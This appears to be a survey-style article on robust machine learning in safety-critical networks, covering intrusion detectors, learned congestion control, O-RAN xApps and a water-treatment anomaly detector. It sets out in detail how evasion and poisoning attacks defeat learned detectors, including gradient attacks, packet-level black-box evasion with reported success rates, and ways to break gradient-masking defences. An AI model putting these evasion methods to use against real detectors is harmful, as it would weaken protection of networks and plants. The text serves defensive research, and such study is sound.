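# Designing Robust Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Networks

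## What are learned components in safety-critical networks, and how do they fail?

A safety-critical network is a communication or control network whose failure can hurt people, damage equipment or cut off a service that people depend on. Examples include mobile networks and the control networks of water and power plants. Engineers used to write the rules that run such networks by hand, but they increasingly give part of the work to learned components, whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to data. Robust machine learning aims to build learned components whose errors stay tolerable when the inputs are unfamiliar or somebody has tampered with them.

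### Four systems

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that labels network traffic as benign or malicious. Many compare traffic with a list of known attack patterns. *Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman et al., 2018) instead uses a model fitted to normal traffic and small enough to run on a cheap router. For every packet, Kitsune computes 115 statistics on the sender's recent traffic, such as bandwidth and packet rate, over five time windows ranging from 100 milliseconds to one minute. A group of small autoencoders (neural networks trained to reproduce their own input) then reconstructs those statistics. The autoencoders reproduce familiar patterns more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so Kitsune uses the reconstruction error as an anomaly score and raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. It has to do this as fast as packets arrive, and on one core of a Raspberry Pi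 it processed about 5,400 packets a second, or one in less than a fifth of a millisecond.

Congestion control means choosing how fast to send data over a link when the sender cannot observe the link's capacity or its other users. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) trained a controller called Aurora by trial and error in a simulator, rewarding throughput and penalizing delay and loss. Aurora makes one decision per monitor interval, a period during which the sending rate stays fixed. Its inputs are three statistics from each of the last few intervals: the trend in latency, the ratio of current latency to the lowest so far, and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. Its output is a number, *a*. If *a* is positive, the sender multiplies its rate by 1 + 0.025*a*; if *a* is negative, it divides the rate by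 1 − 0.025*a*. *Fair-Aurora* (2026) reports that Aurora used 93 percent of a link of varying capacity, nearly 30 percentage points more than CUBIC, the hand-written algorithm that Linux uses by default.

Open radio access networks (O-RAN) let a mobile operator combine equipment from several vendors and install third-party control programs, called xApps, on a shared controller. Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, built an xApp that detects jamming. One version receives a spectrogram, an image of 10 milliseconds of radio signal. The other receives four performance metrics from each of 15 time windows. Both output either "interference" or "no interference". If the label is "no interference", the network packs data onto the signal as densely as it can; otherwise it adapts the encoding to the conditions.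 The control loop has between 10 milliseconds and one second to run.

The fourth system is cyber-physical, meaning that networked computers sense and control a physical process. The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) in Singapore is a scaled-down but working plant, and *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) still lists its data among the most widely used benchmarks for industrial security. Its 25 sensors and 26 actuators, mostly pumps and valves, produce a record of 51 values every second. In *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning*, Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on a week of normal operation to estimate how probable each new record is, given the records before it. Each record's score is the negative logarithm of that probability, so improbable records score high. The detector only raises alarms,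 while conventional industrial controllers run the pumps.

### One wrong output, two kinds of harm

Safety concerns harm from faults and accidents, while security concerns harm from an adversary. The same wrong output can lead to either kind of harm. Official definitions are narrower. In their joint guidance on AI in industrial plants, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber-security agencies, reserve "safety" for physical safety.

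Suppose a tank's level sensor reports less water than there is, and the gap grows slowly. The controller keeps filling the tank while the detector scores every record as normal, and the tank overflows. This is a safety failure if the sensor was wearing out, but an attacker can cause the same error. *DAICS* (Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa, 2020) describes an attack in the SWaT data in which the attackers lowered the reported level by half a millimetre per second for seven minutes, 210 millimetres in all, to make a tank overflow. The detector could receive identical numbers whether the sensor is worn or under attack. Inoue and colleagues compared two detectors, and both had difficulty with gradual changes in sensor values.

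Sensors wear out at a rate that maintenance staff can estimate, and wear does not favor the errors that the detector handles worst. An attacker, however, can look for those errors and choose them deliberately. A low error rate on ordinary data is therefore decent evidence of safety but weak evidence of security.

### Failures without an attacker

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) traces it to gaps in the training data, simulators that differ from reality, and rare situations that become more common.

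The SWaT data contain an example of normal behavior missing from the training data. A standby pump stayed in one state throughout the week of training data, then entered a second, normal state during the test days. A detector trained only on that first week will treat the running standby pump as an anomaly. Standby pumps start when the main pump has failed, so the false alarm would reach the operators while they were already dealing with a breakdown.

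Aurora shows how hard it is to predict which differences between training and test conditions will affect performance. Jay and colleagues trained it on simulated links with bandwidths of 1.2 to 6 megabits per second and latencies of 50 to 500 milliseconds. It worked well at 128 megabits per second, more than 20 times the training maximum, but poorly at a latency of 1 millisecond. They attribute the poor performance to the test environment, where real packet processing added about a millisecond of noise absent from the simulator.

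### Failures that somebody causes

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a deployed model's inputs so that it gives a wrong output. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model misbehaves. Kitsune is vulnerable to something close to poisoning because it treats all traffic during its training period as benign. Mirsky and colleagues warn that an intruder who is already on the network at installation may escape detection afterwards. Chiejina and colleagues also call tampering with live inputs poisoning, whereas the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates evasion from poisoning. The separation is useful because protecting a training set and protecting a live data feed are different tasks.

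A claim that a component resists attack means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For water plants, Abdelaty and colleagues assume an attacker who can reach the supervisory workstation or the sensors themselves, knows what each sensor measures, and wants to disrupt the plant. For cellular networks, *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (2024) assumes a malicious xApp that can read and write the data that other xApps depend on. It justifies this assumption partly on cost, since installing a malicious app is far cheaper than jamming or than enrolling fake network equipment.

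Evasion has a standard mathematical form. The attacker looks for the change d that solves

maximise L(f(x + d), y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ e

and the altered input x + d is called an adversarial example. Take a toy NIDS that receives two features of a connection, packet rate and mean packet size, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

- x is the original input. Here it is a malicious connection with features (0.6, 0.5).
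- f is the model. This one computes z = 4x₁ + 2x₂ − 3 and converts z into a probability of malice, 1/(1 + exp(−z)). For the connection above, z = 0.4 and f(x) = 0.60. With a cut-off of 0.5, the NIDS raises an alert.
- y is the correct label, 1 for malicious.
- L is the loss, which grows as the output moves away from the label. With the usual logarithmic loss it is −ln 0.60, or 0.51.
- d is the pair of changes that the attacker adds to the features, and ‖d‖, its norm, is the size of that pair. Here the norm is the larger of the two changes, ignoring sign.
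- e is the attacker's budget. Let it be 0.1, so that neither feature can move by more than that.

Increasing either feature raises z, so the attacker does best to lower both, with d = (−0.1, −0.1). Then z = −0.2, the probability falls to 0.45, the loss rises to 0.80, and the alert disappears. The other three ways of moving both features by 0.1 leave the alert in place, so random variation of this size would usually do no damage, but an attacker who works out the right direction succeeds every time. Adding features makes a linear model like this one more vulnerable, because the attacker can shift z by e times the sum of the absolute weights, which grows with each feature, whereas random changes largely cancel out.

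An attacker can't read the direction from a single set of weights in a neural network, so they use the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest near x. Chiejina and colleagues did this both in one step and in five smaller steps, clipping the total change to the budget. Their malicious xApp wrote the altered values into the database that the jamming detector reads. With e at 0.1, the spectrogram model's accuracy fell from 98 percent to 0, and the metrics model's fell from 97.9 percent to 3.7 percent. If the detector missed the jammer, the network would keep using its densest encoding during the jamming. The altered spectrograms looked visibly different even at e = 0.03, but the loop takes less than a second, so nobody inspects them by eye.

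The formula is a simplification because it limits only the size of d. Real attackers are also limited by having to produce actual packets or radio signals. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes such threat models as narrow and artificial.

### What the attacker knows

Chiejina and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model completely and can compute its gradient. An attacker who sees only the model's scores can still estimate the gradient by changing each feature slightly in turn and noting whether the score rises or falls. An attacker who sees only the decisions, alert or no alert, learns nothing from a small change unless it flips the decision.

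An attacker in that last position may still be effective. Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, recorded an app's inputs and decisions, trained a copy of the model on them, and used the copy to compute their changes to the inputs. Because an xApp's loop leaves little time to compute a new d for every input, they also prepared in advance a single d that fools the model on many inputs. They report results on par with white-box attacks. They tested only two applications, one on a radio testbed and the other on an emulator, but the results suggest that keeping the model secret offers little protection.

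An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. For example, if a filter rejects large jumps in any one feature, an adaptive attacker spreads the change over many features. An attacker who copies a defended model partly adapts to the defence without special effort, because the copy also picks up some of the defence's effect on the model's decisions. Gajjar and colleagues found that their attack could still work on models hardened with adversarial training, which is training on inputs altered to make the model fail.

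### When outputs change the next inputs

A controller's output changes its own next input, whereas a NIDS that mislabels a packet has little effect on the next one if nobody acts on the label. When Aurora sends too fast, buffers along the path fill up, and the delays and losses come later. This lag matters in training. Jay and colleagues varied the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. At zero, where only the immediate reward counted, the model failed to learn a useful policy, but at 0.99 it learned quickly.

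Errors can also accumulate. An output of 1 raises Aurora's sending rate by 2.5 percent, which is harmless once, but 28 such outputs in a row double the rate. Aurora should then slow down if latency and loss are high, a requirement set out in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). But it may have had little training for this. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) reports that Aurora's training runs began at 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's bandwidth and mostly involved low congestion. A controller that overshoots badly can therefore cause its own distribution shift by creating conditions it wasn't trained for.

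Other controllers on the same link add to the difficulty. In the simulations of *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021), two Aurora flows never reached a stable split of the capacity. The test was hardly neutral, since the paper proposes a competing algorithm and Aurora was designed for the internet and trained with a single sender. Still, the result is a reason not to approve a controller based only on tests in which it runs alone.

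### Secure by design

A learned component is secure by design if its designers set the security requirements before training and build the surrounding system to stay safe when the model is wrong.

Setting requirements before training matters because training has effects that are hard to undo. If an operator doesn't want Kitsune to learn an existing intruder's traffic as normal, somebody has to check the network before the training period starts, because afterwards the intruder's packets are part of the baseline. Likewise, an operator who decides early which xApps may write to the shared database can prevent the attack of Chiejina and colleagues, whatever model the jamming detector uses.

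The National Academies state that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect and that system design has to allow for this. In practice, that means adding a second line of protection that does not share the model's weaknesses. Mirsky and colleagues suggest running a conventional pattern-matching NIDS beside Kitsune if the network may already be compromised. In the water plant, a mechanical float switch that shuts the inlet valve at a fixed height would prevent the overflow whether the sensor is worn or an attacker is lowering its readings, because the switch uses neither the sensor nor the detector. But a float switch guards only against the hazard it was installed for, which is why established safety engineering, as the National Academies describe it, analyzes hazards first, then sets safety requirements, and only then designs the system.

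## What can an attacker really change?

The attack on the toy NIDS subtracted 0.1 from both a connection's packet rate and its mean packet size. An intruder can't do that directly, because the detector computes both numbers from the packets it observes. The intruder can only send different packets or change their timing, and the detector then recomputes every feature.

A model's feature space is the set of numerical vectors it can receive. Traffic space is the set of packet sequences that someone can send over a network, one case of what the wider literature calls problem space. An attack in feature space is easier to compute, but a defender can learn about real intruders from it only if some actual traffic produces the same vector.

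### Two extra packets

Take a flow, meaning the packets of one connection, that consists of ten packets of 100 bytes each. The intruder adds two packets of 1,400 bytes. The flow now has 3,800 bytes in 12 packets, so the mean packet size rises from 100 to about 317 bytes. Divided by 1,500 bytes, the usual maximum on Ethernet, that is a shift of 0.14. Two extra packets therefore exceed a feature-space limit of 0.1, the budget in the toy example. Other features move as well:

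- The packet count rises from 10 to 12.
- The total rises from 1,000 to 3,800 bytes.
- The largest packet grows from 100 to 1,400 bytes, a shift of 0.87 on the same scale.
- The standard deviation of packet size rises from 0 to about 484 bytes.

A robustness test that lets each feature move by at most 0.1 leaves out this easy change. It also includes vectors that no flow can have, such as one where the mean rises by 150 bytes while the count and the total stay the same, even though the mean is the total divided by the count.

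The toy NIDS shows both problems. Suppose the intruder can delay packets but can't shrink them. The original attack is then impossible because it requires lowering the mean packet size. But the intruder can still slow the connection by a quarter, which lowers the packet rate from 0.6 to 0.45 and brings z to −0.2, the same value the original attack reached. This removes the alert, but a test that limits shifts to 0.1 would miss the attack because it shifts the packet rate by 0.15.

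### Four constraints on a real attack

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of this problem. In it, a function φ maps an object to its features, so a flow z has the features x = φ(z). An attacker who has found a promising vector x + d still needs a flow z′ for which φ(z′) = x + d. There may be many such flows or none. The attacker also cannot always follow the gradient back to the packets, as with the pixels of an image, because features such as packet counts change in jumps.

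Pierazzi and colleagues worked mainly on Android malware, but their four constraints apply to traffic too.

- Available transformations are the edits that the attacker is able to make. A sender can pad a packet or hold it back, but can't make it arrive before it was sent.
- Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does its job. Pierazzi and colleagues define this through a set of tests on which the original and the altered version must agree. A password-guessing attack, for example, has to go on guessing passwords.
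- Plausibility means that a human analyst who inspects the object would take it for a genuine one.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives whatever happens before the model receives its input. If a gateway discards packets with wrong checksums, an attack that relies on such packets fails there.

Meeting these constraints usually changes features that the attacker didn't mean to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write the result as x + d + η, where η is the vector of side effects. If the intruder in the ten-packet example only wanted to raise the mean, the changes in count, total, maximum and spread are all part of η. Side effects don't follow the gradient, so they can make the traffic look more or less malicious, and the attacker generally can't compute their impact in advance.

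Two theorems connect problem-space and feature-space attacks. A problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the feature limits that the real constraints imply. If the attacker can also produce every feature vector within those limits exactly, through some valid edit, then a problem-space attack must exist. An attacker who can set each pixel of an image independently meets this second condition, but one who sends packets rarely does.

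The first theorem's apparent guarantee, that a model robust in feature space is also safe in traffic space, holds only if the tested limits contain everything that the real constraints allow. A limit of 0.1 per feature doesn't contain the flow with two extra packets. Pierazzi and colleagues likewise argue that a maximum feature-space change is less relevant to problem-space attacks.

The constraints don't make real attacks rare, either. Pierazzi and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the detector completely but can only add code to a malicious app. They evaded DREBIN, a well-known Android malware detector, and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Producing an altered app took a few minutes on average. A short connection, though, has much less room for extra bytes than an app has for extra code.

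### Examples that break the rules

Ordinary adversarial examples can violate the rules of network traffic. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) ran seven well-known attacks against a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, a common intrusion dataset, and altered only malicious records. They then filtered out records that contradicted themselves, such as a connection marked as both TCP and UDP, or a TCP connection to a service that runs only over UDP. Up to 80.3 percent of the adversarial examples were invalid. For most of the attacks, applying the constraints reduced severity, their measure of the classifier's vulnerability, by 52.49 to 99.84 percent. They consider attacks that slightly change every feature less suitable for network traffic than one that changes only a few.

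These figures are good evidence that attacks borrowed from image recognition exaggerate the danger. They are weaker evidence about how much danger remains. NSL-KDD dates from 2009 and reworks the data of a 1999 competition, so its traffic is a poor stand-in for that of a current network. The filter checks rules about features and never builds a packet, which means that some of the surviving records may still match no real traffic. There is also an error in the other direction. The seven attacks ignored the rules while they searched, and the filter removed the offenders afterwards. An attacker who searched only among valid records might do considerably better. (A sentence in the paper's conclusion claims that constraints often amplify the attacks' impact, which is hard to square with its own main result.)

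Newer work still alters features directly. In *NetDiffuser*, Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model, which generates realistic data from noise, to make altered records resemble natural traffic. They change only features that correlate weakly with the rest, between 16 and 30 depending on the dataset. This is more careful than changing every feature, but weak correlation doesn't guarantee that real packets could produce the altered record. For example, they treat the smallest forward packet size as changeable, but acknowledge that changing it can influence the mean. Their attacker also knows the whole model and adjusts features that the detector has already extracted, which an outsider has no obvious way to do.

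### The case that evasion is impractical

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) challenge that kind of assumption in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a draft circulated for comment. They reviewed attack research published since 2022 and drew up a tree of everything an attacker would need. An outsider can't reach the feature vector and doesn't know which features the detector uses. Many features, such as yes/no flags and statistics on the victim's replies, are hard to change. A NIDS reports to its operators, so the attacker gets no feedback to learn from. Any change to the packets may also break the attack they carry.

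Researchers often avoid the feedback problem by assuming that the attacker can read the detector's output. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that such an attacker could evade the detector by trial and error, without gradients, and that an intruder with that much access is a bigger problem for an organization than the weaknesses of its model.

They don't claim that evasion is impossible. They identify three routes that are at least partly practical, each with a drawback:

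- Random padding requires no knowledge of the detector, but it can make malicious traffic easier to detect.
- An attacker can try to infer the detector's reactions from response times or processor load. These signals are noisy, and collecting them takes prolonged access, which increases the chance of discovery.
- An attacker can train a copy of the detector on similar traffic. The example that they examine assumed access to half of the target's training data.

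Their other argument is that regularly retraining a detector changes its gradients, so an attack computed against one version may fail against the next. To test this, elShehaby and Matrawy trained three detectors on a dataset from 2018 and gave the attacker full knowledge of each model as it stood on the first day. They then retrained the detectors daily on data without adversarial examples. Under one multi-step gradient attack, a convolutional network's accuracy fell from 99.7 to 58.4 percent on the first day. Against the same attack, its accuracy was 93.0 percent after one retraining and 97.1 percent after two. A linear model's accuracy fell from 99.8 to 15.0 percent and returned to 99.8 percent after one retraining.

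The third detector, a plain neural network, recovered less fully. It caught nearly all malicious traffic before the attack, but only half under the fresh attack. It caught 89.6 percent after one retraining and 86.1 percent after two, so about one malicious flow in seven still got through two days after the attacker's knowledge had gone out of date.

The experiment covers three days and alters feature vectors rather than packets. elShehaby and Matrawy chose a strong attacker because they reasoned that a defence that works against an attacker with full knowledge should also work against one with less. But their attacker has full knowledge only on the first day and never studies the retrained model. Retraining clearly makes old knowledge less useful, but the experiment doesn't test how well it works against an attacker who studies each new version of the model. elShehaby and Matrawy also expect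 retraining to do little against random padding, which uses no knowledge of the model.

### Attacks built from packets

*PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that addresses the complaint about impossible traffic. The attack alters a malicious flow one packet at a time and computes the flow's statistics from the result, so the mean, the total and the count always agree. It may lengthen packets and change their timing, but it incurs a penalty for straying from the original attack's sending rate. In tests on five kinds of malicious traffic and six detectors, an average of 92.78 percent of the flows that a detector had previously caught passed as benign, with a range from 87.4 to 96.9 percent.

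In the password-guessing attacks that got through, the sending rate differed from the original by 40 to 76 percent on average, depending on the detector, and You and colleagues suggest that slowing down helped. An attacker who guesses at half speed can still succeed but needs twice as long. The study used recorded datasets and didn't test the altered attacks against a live target, so the claim that these attacks still work rests on rules about rate, flags and content.

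PLAA is a weaker answer to the complaint about access. You et al. assume an attacker who knows neither the detector's features nor its structure but can obtain its feedback. Yet in training, the attack uses the detector's class probabilities and the same flow statistics the detector receives, and an outsider would have neither.

In the second attack, *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) disguises one application's traffic as another's, against classifiers that decide from the first 30 packets of a connection. The attacker trains on local substitute classifiers and never queries the real one, so it gets no feedback. It can pad packets to add up to 30 percent more bytes and delay them to add up to 50 percent more time, but it can't insert, remove, split, shrink or reorder packets.

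The setting is censorship evasion, where the user controls both ends of an encrypted tunnel and can shape traffic in both directions. An intruder attacking a server, however, can't shape the server's replies. Wu and colleagues haven't tested the method on anomaly detection.

Their most useful result for judging whether an attack is practical comes from comparing two attackers. One sees all 30 packets before choosing any changes, while the other must send each packet before seeing the next, as in a live connection. The table gives the share of flows that fooled the classifier on VANT, a dataset of encrypted tunnel traffic in five classes, and on UTMobileNet, a dataset of mobile traffic from 12 applications.

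| Outcome and dataset | Sees all 30 packets first | Acts packet by packet |
|---|---|---|
| Taken for the chosen application, VANT | 82.0% | 33.2% |
| Taken for the chosen application, UTMobileNet | 81.8% | 5.6% |
| Taken for any wrong application, VANT | 90.1% | 56.3% |
| Taken for any wrong application, UTMobileNet | 89.7% | 41.9% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, since the right-hand one averages over classifiers that decide after 5, 10, 15, 20 or 30 packets. But on VANT the packet-by-packet attacker never got above 37.9 percent for the chosen application at any of those points, so the averaging doesn't explain the gap. The gap probably exists because the attacker can't change a packet once it has been sent. An attacker with a fixed padding budget has to decide how much to add to the third packet without knowing whether the fourth will need it more.

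Wu and colleagues treat the left-hand column as an upper bound. Which column is closer to an intruder's real chances of success probably depends on the attack. The author of malware that follows a fixed script can know its packets in advance, though not the replies, while someone relaying a live session knows neither. A NIDS that outputs only "benign" or "malicious" has just one possible wrong answer, so the lower two rows are the closer comparison. However, a wrong answer is presumably easier to produce when there are four or eleven possible ones.

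The disguised flows are real traffic. Wu and colleagues replayed 200 of them, produced with all 30 packets in view, through a software-based test network, and 80.1 percent were still classified as the chosen application. But the flows may not be plausible, because the encryption handshake keeps the original application's fingerprint. A detector that compared the fingerprint with the packet sizes might flag the mismatch.

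NetGuise also tests an attacker who retrains, which the retraining experiment did not. In each of four rounds, the classifier trained on the previous round's disguised traffic, and the attacker then trained against the new classifier. The attacker's success rate on VANT, again with all 30 packets in view, fell from 82.4 to 43.5 percent. The classifier's gains shrank each round, from 19.6 points in the first to 3.3 in the last. Retraining is therefore worth doing, but an attacker who also retrains can keep about half of the original success rate.

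Limiting what the attacker could change worked better. When the classifier waited for 100 packets, of which NetGuise altered only the first 30, the attack's success rate fell to 26.1 percent, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary traffic. An attacker who also altered the later packets might succeed more often. When the classifier used only the direction of each packet, which padding and delay can't affect, the success rate fell to 2.74 percent. But the classifier's F1, a score that combines missed and false detections, dropped from 97.2 to 41.5 percent on unaltered traffic. The features an attacker can't change may not contain enough information to classify traffic well.

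On this evidence, elShehaby and Matrawy's argument is most convincing for an outsider who gets no feedback and must act during a live connection. It is weaker if the attacker can observe the detector's decisions or plan the traffic in advance.

What an attacker can change also depends on labor, since someone has to study the target, guess its features and redo the work after each retraining. AI agents could plausibly reduce that work, but neither PLAA nor NetGuise measures whether they do. General evaluations of AI systems' hacking skills don't measure it either, because breaking into a test system doesn't show how much work it takes to get past a learned detector.

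### Writing the threat model down

Much of this disagreement is about who the attacker is, so a threat model should cover at least the attacker's goal, position, knowledge, feedback, permitted changes and budget. Whether feature-space tests are realistic depends largely on the attacker's position. An xApp with write access to a shared database, or an intruder who falsifies a sensor reading, sets the model's inputs directly and so doesn't need to solve the inverse problem of finding packets that produce the desired inputs.

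Testers should set the limit on an attacker's changes in the units the attacker works in, such as bytes, seconds or millimetres. They can then work out which feature vectors those changes produce, instead of choosing a limit like 0.1 without knowing whether it corresponds to any real change.

Both columns below are illustrations. The first borrows its budget from NetGuise, and the second follows the slow overflow attack in the SWaT data.

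| | NIDS at an office gateway | Anomaly detector in a water plant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Guess passwords on a server without an alert, at no less than two-thirds of normal speed | Make a tank overflow without an alarm |
| Position | An infected office computer, with no access to the gateway | The supervisory workstation, with control over one level reading |
| Knowledge | The general type of detector and some public datasets, but not its features or weights | What each sensor measures and its normal range, but not the detector's weights |
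| Feedback | No scores or alerts; only whether a connection is cut off | The operators' screen, including alarms |
| Permitted changes | Pad and delay its own packets | Replace the level reading with another value in the sensor's range; no access to flow meters or the float switch |
| Budget | 30 percent more bytes and 50 percent more time | Half a millimetre per second, 210 millimetres in total |

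Changing one row can change which evidence applies. If the infected computer could also read the detector's scores, PLAA's results would be more relevant to the office network than NetGuise's packet-by-packet results. If the water plant intruder could falsify the flow readings as well as the level reading, they could make the two agree, and a check that compares them would no longer expose the false level.

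## Do proposed defences survive attacks designed against them?

Most defences that researchers have retested with adaptive attacks turned out much weaker than first measured. Often the original attack had failed for a reason that an informed attacker could work around.

### Hidden gradients

The toy NIDS shows how this can happen. It computes z = 4x₁ + 2x₂ − 3 and raises an alert when z is positive. Suppose a developer adds a "defence" that multiplies z by 100. The sign of z stays the same, so the detector makes the same decisions and keeps its clean accuracy.

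For the malicious connection at (0.6, 0.5), though, z rises from 0.4 to 40. The probability of malice, f(x), is now so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the loss, (f(x) − 1) × (400, 200), is therefore zero. An attacker who follows the gradient gets no direction and leaves the connection unchanged, so the detector passes the test.

Lowering both features by 0.1 still removes the alert, because it takes z to −20. An attacker who knows about the multiplication uses the gradient of z instead of the gradient of the loss, and gets (400, 200), the same direction as before. An attacker who knows nothing about the model can try all four ways of moving both features by 0.1 and see which one removes the alert.

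In gradient masking, the defended model no longer gives an attacker useful gradients, but the adversarial examples still exist. An attack that isn't designed against the defence fails on both masked and robust models, so its failure doesn't show which kind a model is.

### Two rounds of broken defences

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers that one conference had accepted that year. Each defence's inventors claimed it could resist an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially, while staying within the limits on image changes that each defence's inventors had set.

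Each cause of gradient masking required a different attack technique. Some defences put an operation without a usable gradient in front of the model, such as rounding every traffic feature to the nearest 0.05. The attacker computes the output with the rounding in place, but computes the gradient as if the rounding did nothing. Other defences change the input or the model at random, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If a defence runs the input through such a long computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes, the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of a variable that bypasses the computation.

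The two defences that didn't mask gradients both used adversarial training. The better one still classified 47 percent of the altered images correctly.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack is failing because of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient finds none.
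- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some inputs.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the attack's success.

Almost no defence papers tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences to find out whether these tests had become good enough. They got past all thirteen, although almost all of the original papers had tried adaptive attacks.

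Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample wasn't random. But they didn't choose defences based on whether the attacks succeeded, and they contacted the inventors of every defence before publishing. All who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

The new attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Another was to maximize a quantity that didn't track the attack's success, so that even a perfect search could end with an input that the model still classified correctly. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing can't be fully automated, because someone has to work out what each defence depends on. They argue that the original tests didn't support the claims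 made for the defences, but they don't dismiss the underlying ideas as worthless.

Adaptive testing has also lowered the measured strength of defences for language models.

### An attacker who learns from blocked traffic

Gradient masking doesn't protect against attacks that don't use gradients. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents one such attack, NetMasquerade. It needs no knowledge of the detector's features, model or training data, and its only feedback is whether traffic got through.

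An attacker couldn't see even the verdict of a NIDS that only alerts its operators. Liu and colleagues instead assume a detector that sits on the victim's incoming link and drops or slows whatever it labels malicious. The attacker sends a probe with the packet sizes and timing of the planned attack but with harmless contents. If the host behind the detector replies, the probe got through; otherwise, the detector probably blocked it.

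The attack uses two neural networks. The first, Traffic-BERT, was trained on more than a million flows of ordinary internet traffic. It learned which packet sizes and delays are typical at each point in a flow by filling in the 15 percent of them that were hidden during training. The second, a small network, decides where to change the malicious flow. At each step it picks an existing packet to delay differently or a place to insert an extra packet, and Traffic-BERT supplies the values. The attack makes at most ten changes to a flow and never changes the contents or sizes of the original packets.

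The small network learns by trial and error from a reward with three terms:

reward = gain in the share of packets that get through − β for each change + γ × effectiveness

The constants β and γ weight the last two terms. For a flooding attack, effectiveness is the sending rate, so the network can't earn a high reward by slowing the flood until it is harmless. For phishing, where the harm comes from the contents, Liu and colleagues suggest setting the effectiveness term to zero.

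NetMasquerade was tested on six detectors and twelve kinds of attack, including scans, floods, botnets and encrypted web attacks. It was compared with two random attacks that made the same number of changes, one altering only delays and the other also inserting packets. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the kinds of attack except in the last column.

| Detector | Random delays | Random delays and insertions | NetMasquerade | NetMasquerade, lowest case |
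|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 10.87 | 52.18 | 98.78 | 93.55 |
| FlowLens | 18.02 | 52.93 | 97.17 | 91.02 |
| NetBeacon | 19.42 | 39.20 | 98.09 | 84.48 |
| Recurrent neural network | 12.56 | 44.92 | 97.82 | 84.85 |
| Flow statistics with a plain neural network | 22.24 | 50.32 | 96.26 | 74.75 |
| Kitsune | 11.65 | 41.59 | 91.77 | 75.22 |

NetMasquerade's average is 96.65 percent. (The paper's text gives 99.1 percent for Kitsune, but only the table's figure of 91.77 percent fits that average.) The lowest single result was 74.75 percent, for encrypted spam against the plain neural network.

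The random attacks were allowed the same number of changes as NetMasquerade, so NetMasquerade's advantage comes from choosing those changes well. This advantage matters most against Whisper, which analyzes traffic by frequency and was designed to be robust. Researchers had used random delays and insertions as a standard test for such detectors. In these experiments, Whisper caught nearly half of the malicious flows under that test but only about one in eighty under NetMasquerade.

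The type of model made little difference. Whisper, FlowLens and NetBeacon use older machine-learning methods and the other three use neural networks, but on average all six missed more than 90 percent of the flows altered by the attack, including Kitsune, which did best.

Some of the conditions favored the attacker. The original recordings of the four botnets contained almost no benign traffic, so Liu and colleagues trained the detectors on benign flows recorded at one point on the internet backbone in August 2023. Traffic-BERT had learned from flows recorded at the same point in June. The researchers argue that this doesn't compromise the black-box setting, but a real attacker might not have such a close match for a victim's normal traffic. The overlap explains little of the overall result, though, because the average success against Kitsune was still 89.5 percent over the other eight kinds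 of attack.

The test machine sent the altered flows through a network card as real packets, but the attacks were recordings and the detectors ran in a laboratory. The inserted packets must also be ones that the victim ignores, such as TCP packets with incorrect sequence numbers. If a gateway discarded them before they reached the detector, the attacker could only delay packets.

### How many probes it takes

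An attacker who needs a million probes will probably be caught before learning much. Liu and colleagues measured how attackers' average success against NetBeacon across three datasets grew with the number of probes.

| Probes | Share of the final success rate |
|---|---|
| 200 | 35.6% |
| 500 | 70.4% |
| 1,000 | 88.9% |

These figures are shares of the final success rate, not success rates themselves. Final rates against NetBeacon were mostly close to 100 percent, so the absolute figures should be only slightly lower. Learning usually levelled off between 1,000 and 2,000 probes, though spam against the recurrent network could take more.

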